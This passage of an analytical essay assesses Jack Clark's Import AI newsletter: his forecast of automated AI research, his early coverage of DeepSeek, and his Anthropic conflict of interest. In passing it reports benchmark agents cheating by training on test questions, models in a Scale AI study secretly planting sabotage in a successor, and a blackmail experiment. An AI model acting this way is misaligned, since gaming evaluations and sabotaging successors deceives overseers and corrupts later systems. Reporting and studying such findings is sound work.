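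The rebuttal used some of Clark's own evidence against him. In the PostTrainBench tests, some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or downloading a model someone else had already improved. An agent that does this raises its score without doing the research, and the error could carry over into every later system. Likewise, completing a 12-hour task half the time may be good enough for an assistant whose work someone checks, but not for a researcher working alone. The author also pointed out that training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and depends on chips, electricity and data centres, which better software can't supply quickly.

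A forecast made separately from Clark's fell between these two. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about twice the previous estimate. The forecaster was impressed by the same sort of progress as Clark but arrived at half his probability.

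Part of the disagreement is about what the forecast means. Clark predicted an AI system that *could* train a successor, whether or not a company let it try. Such a system might not set off an intelligence explosion, because it might do the same work as today's researchers at a lower cost and still have to wait for the same chips. One reader of the rebuttal complained that nobody had given a checkable definition, and asked how anyone would know whether the forecast had come true if Anthropic never ran the experiment.

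### The evidence by late 2026

In its June report, Anthropic tried to answer the objection about research taste. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model from November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The comparison favored the models, however, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the humans had chosen badly.

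Clark had also cited OpenAI's plan to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced that month that it had met the goal. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

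The evidence about AI's creativity has changed more. In May, Clark could cite only one mildly interesting Erdős problem, but by the autumn AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It is no longer reasonable to doubt the forecast, which has two years left to run, on the ground that AI can't produce original ideas. A better reason for doubt is that mathematicians can check a proof soon after they receive it, whereas an AI laboratory may need months of expensive training to learn whether a research idea was good.

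No official appears to have cited the May essay as a reason for a decision. The clearest government intervention that spring came a few days before the essay, when the White House asked Anthropic not to give more people access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the concern seemed to be cyberattacks. In June, Mowshowitz's *AI #172* noted that the government had told CAISI, its testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations, which is the opposite of the openness Clark has asked for since 2018.

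Pressure on the government to deal with automated research later came from inside the industry. In issue 467, *Self-sustaining AI viruses; pacing AI progress; confusion about AI and creativity*, Clark covered an appeal in which about 1,300 employees of AI laboratories asked the United States government to help control the pace of this research. They shared Clark's concern, but they didn't need to learn about the automation from a newsletter because it was happening where they worked.

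## How do researchers, journalists and commentators use and judge the newsletter?

In most weeks, the response to Import AI comes from other writers, who quote it, link to it or find papers through it, rather than from people in politics. One of the fullest records of this is the blog of Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. He quoted Clark or linked to his work twelve times between October 2022 and April 2025.

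### Everyday uses

Willison cites Clark for facts, opinions and technical analysis. On 20 January 2025 he quoted that day's issue, *Import AI 396* (Clark, 2025), on Microsoft's plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that year. Clark had found the figure in a long Microsoft blog post and compared it with the $10 billion cost of the James Webb telescope. A week later Willison quoted Clark's opinion that bold and curious people would use AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. In November 2024 he had relied on Clark's calculation that Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese programming model, had learned from about 23 trillion tokens (short fragments of text), which Clark thought was the most that any developer had disclosed for a single language model.

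All of this shows only that people use material from the newsletter. Willison usually adds no comment, so his posts show what he found worth repeating, not whether it changed his mind. Some of the twelve posts don't draw on the newsletter, including one about an interview Clark gave to Politico.

The clearest credit from a journalist is still the fragment on Clark's *About* page about the paper he "first flagged". The reporter adds that Clark is OpenAI's policy director but "is speaking in a personal capacity", and so treats the newsletter as separate from his job. The fragment names neither the paper nor the publication. Several other fragments on the page repeat a quotation Clark gave as an OpenAI spokesman and don't mention the newsletter.

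Researchers' use of Import AI is harder to see. Nobody appears to have counted the academic papers that cite it, and a count would miss much of its use, because a researcher who discovers a paper there will normally cite the paper itself. In issue 396 Clark criticised a paper about training AI on Intel's Gaudi chips because it compared a 2019 chip with a 2017 Nvidia chip. He thanked the paper's authors for confirming by email which Intel chip they had used. This is some evidence of direct contact with researchers, but they may not have been readers, since Clark could have written to them first.

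### DeepSeek before the market fall

DeepSeek is a good test of whether the newsletter notices important things early. On 27 January 2025 investors sold American technology shares in response to the Chinese company's new R1 model. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, lost more than $600 billion in market value, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, put the total loss on American shares at over $1 trillion.

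Clark had been writing about DeepSeek for a year. On 15 January 2024, in *Import AI 356* (Clark, 2024), he reported that the company's largest model beat Facebook's LLaMa 2 on most of the English tests and all of the Chinese ones, but came a distant second to GPT-4 on three other tests. He concluded that teams in many countries now knew how to build a language model from start to finish, and didn't single DeepSeek out as a threat.

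By May Clark was more impressed. *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024) led with DeepSeek-V2, a model with 236 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model is cheap to run because it uses only 21 billion of them for each token and compresses the information it stores about earlier text. Clark wrote that "Made in China" would become a thing for AI models, as it had for electric cars and drones. He also pointed out that China had many talented teams despite American limits on chip exports.

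Clark gave his strongest notice of DeepSeek on 3 December 2024, eight weeks before the market fall. In *Import AI 393* (Clark, 2024), he called it "likely the best AI research team in China" for its size, and the first company to publicly match OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem before answering. He quoted an interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power, with a factor of two due to weaker model designs and training and another factor of two due to less efficient use of data. Clark concluded that computing power was the only thing still separating Chinese laboratories from Western ones.

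DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the same day as issue 396, which doesn't mention the company. Clark covered R1 in the next issue, *Import AI 397* (Clark, 2025), dated the day of the fall. He thought people were overlooking the most important result in DeepSeek's paper. The company had used R1 to produce about 800,000 samples, including worked reasoning, and trained other models on them, and those models became much better at reasoning. Anyone could now do the same, because DeepSeek had released the model and the method. Clark argued that governments could no longer control such systems by restricting chips and electricity.

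A regular reader would therefore have known by early December that DeepSeek was a serious competitor, but would have found no reason in the newsletter to sell Nvidia shares. None of the three earlier items covered how a cheap Chinese model might affect the stock market. The December item suggested a reason to keep the shares, since chips look more valuable if they are the only thing a strong rival lacks.

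The Chinese news outlet 36Kr noticed DeepSeek before Clark did. It interviewed Liang in May 2023, as ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, noted, and issue 356 came eight months later. Clark relied on Zihan Wang's translation for the interview he quoted in December. Other English-language specialists also followed DeepSeek. The podcast Last Week in AI discussed DeepSeek-V2 around its release, and *DeepSeek v3*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, examined how the next model could have cost only about $5.5 million in computing time to train.

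Clark noticed DeepSeek early compared with people in power. TIME reported that an open DeepSeek model had surprised many AI researchers and American officials, who had believed that China was behind. Meyer wrote that the Trump administration, then a week old, appeared to have been caught off guard along with investors. Clark's items on DeepSeek had no visible effect on the administration.

### Credibility and tone

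This kind of record affects how people judge Clark's predictions. In early 2025 he told Politico that by late 2026 or early 2027, AI systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and be able to use every kind of computer interface. In a short blog post about the interview, titled *Politico*, Willison (2025) wrote that he tended to ignore statements with so much "future-facing hype" and was especially wary of AI laboratories that were raising money and trying to influence American policy. But he took Clark more seriously than many other sources because of Clark's "excellent long-running newsletter".

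Willison's is the most useful published judgment of Import AI because he says what the newsletter changed for him. It also explains why the newsletter is valuable to Anthropic even when an issue never mentions the company. Readers who learn to trust Clark on other people's papers may also trust his forecasts, and that trust can help his company raise money.

The forecast has partly come true. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems this year, but they still struggle with some interfaces. In issue 479 Clark reported on Realtime-Bench, a test in which AI agents use websites and play games that keep changing while the agent thinks. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of the tasks. When the researchers paused the clock to let models think, the strongest passed 70% or more.

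Readers could disagree about whether the newsletter is alarmist. *The Mind at the Frontier* (April 2026), a post on a little-known blog about fifty issues of Import AI, praises Clark for reporting frightening results "without editorial alarm". Its example is issue 450's report on a study of cyberattacks, in which AI systems completed an average of 1.7 steps of an attack in August 2024 and 9.8 by February 2026. The best single run completed 22 of 32 steps. The post appeared a month before Clark's forecast about AI building its own successor.

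The praise fits many, but not all, of Clark's news items. In issue 397 he wrote of "a sense of lurking horror" at how useful AI had become. In issue 480 he covered a thin glove from Meta with sensors that record how a hand grips things. He wrote in the headline that Meta was building the hands a superintelligence needs "to take over the world". He explained that he finds it helpful to ask how an AI would use each new invention, and that he wasn't endorsing this future. Still, a critic who thinks Anthropic spreads fear could fairly quote the headline, particularly because Meta is a competitor.

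Clark has made a version of the critics' argument himself. In a 2024 essay that Willison called "fascinating", he discussed OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. By the time Willison wrote, a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $20 to train. Clark thought the forecast harms would arrive eventually, but that forecasters had a poor record of predicting when they would arrive or how bad they would be. He called it "a big problem" to justify policies with such forecasts. He also warned against giving governments new powers lightly, because governments rarely give them back.

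Critics who accuse Clark of company messaging have mostly attacked Anthropic, as Sacks did, rather than the weekly summaries. Their suspicion is easier to understand given a remark that Willison (2026) quoted in March. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Dunn asked about this experiment in Congress. The remark shows that Anthropic has designed research partly to persuade officials, which readers should bear in mind when Clark covers the company's work. It wasn't about Import AI, though, and it doesn't make the experiment's result false.

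### Clark's stake in Anthropic

Clark has a stake in Anthropic, and his newsletter covers its products, its rivals and the governments that regulate it. In an October 2026 note, he described himself as a narrator, a participant and a translator, and said he was trying to be truthful and to be clear about "my own culpability". He called this effort "a forever work-in-progress". The admission is welcome, but readers can't tell from it which items to treat with caution.

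Clark discloses some of his connections to the people he covers. In issue 381 he summarised a plan by the researcher Cullen O'Keefe for countries to regulate AI at home and share its benefits abroad, and told readers that O'Keefe was a former colleague. He has been less careful with Claude, and in two items about it he did not mention that he co-founded the company that sells it. In issue 372 he covered a paper about tricking AI models into answering harmful requests, tried all of its prompts on Claude 3 Opus and reported that none worked, which he took as support for the idea that larger, smarter models are harder to trick. In issue 397 he wrote that Claude responds to his requests "basically perfectly".

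Many subscribers know that Clark works at Anthropic, and his *About* page gives his job. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) told readers that he was taking paternity leave from Anthropic and would try to keep the newsletter going. This suggests that Import AI is a personal project and not a task the company gives him, though his financial interest is the same in either case.

Clark's conflict of interest matters most when he comments on what a paper means for policy. His praise for DeepSeek, a competitor, looks independent, but strong Chinese models also help the case for tighter export controls, which he later made to Congress on Anthropic's behalf. In *Import AI 473*, he summarised a strategy paper by RAND, an American research organisation, then added his own view, likening the country's current approach to AI to spending everything on a faster car and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or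 brakes. He might have thought the same if he had stayed in journalism, but the comparison also supports the safety rules that Anthropic wants.

### A count of four issues

Issues 479 to 482, from autumn 2026, together contain 17 news items. Sorting them by who did the work they describe gives a rough idea of what Clark chooses to cover.

| Who did the work | Items |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 5 |
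| Start-ups | 5 |
| United States government bodies | 3 |
| Meta and Google | 2 |
| Scale AI, an AI data company | 1 |
| Researchers whom Clark doesn't name | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 |

Three of the five university and institute items are Chinese. The subjects range from a model that analyses radar signals to a system for measuring cucumbers in a greenhouse. Clark covered no Anthropic papers in these issues, but their absence is less remarkable because he didn't cover any from OpenAI either.

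Anthropic or its models come up in eight of the 17 items. In four, the models do very well: Claude Opus 5 was the best at tuning software for Huawei's chips, Claude Fable 5.2 was one of two reliable models in the Livermore experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 made the best use of a research budget, and a start-up used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing. Three other mentions are neutral.

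Scale AI asked models to help build a successor while secretly carrying out a harmful side task, such as planting a hidden preference in it. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 planted the sabotage in about half of their runs, more than any other model tested. Clark reported this unflattering result plainly and argued for spending more on oversight.

Outsiders produced all of these results, and Claude may be good enough that any honest newsletter would report many wins for it. To detect bias, someone would have to check whether Claude does worse in the papers Clark passed over than in those he chose. Clark does leave a gap in disclosure, because he doesn't remind readers of his connection to Anthropic in any of the eight items.

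Seventeen items are too few to show how often he covers the company's research. None of the 17 was about Anthropic's own work, but that would still happen about 5% of the time if each item had about a 16% chance of being on that subject.

Other issues from 2026 show how much the count depends on which issues are sampled. None of the five items in issue 473 came from Anthropic. In issue 478, which came just before the four counted, Clark reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 18.5% of the tasks in ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software on which every model had scored zero in May. He didn't give any rival's latest score. The next item was about weaknesses that OpenAI had found in its own security, and Clark called the company's account "a nice post".

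Issue 454, from earlier in the year, did cover Anthropic's research, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. The company had Claude agents research how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. The agents scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, compared with 0.23 for human researchers.
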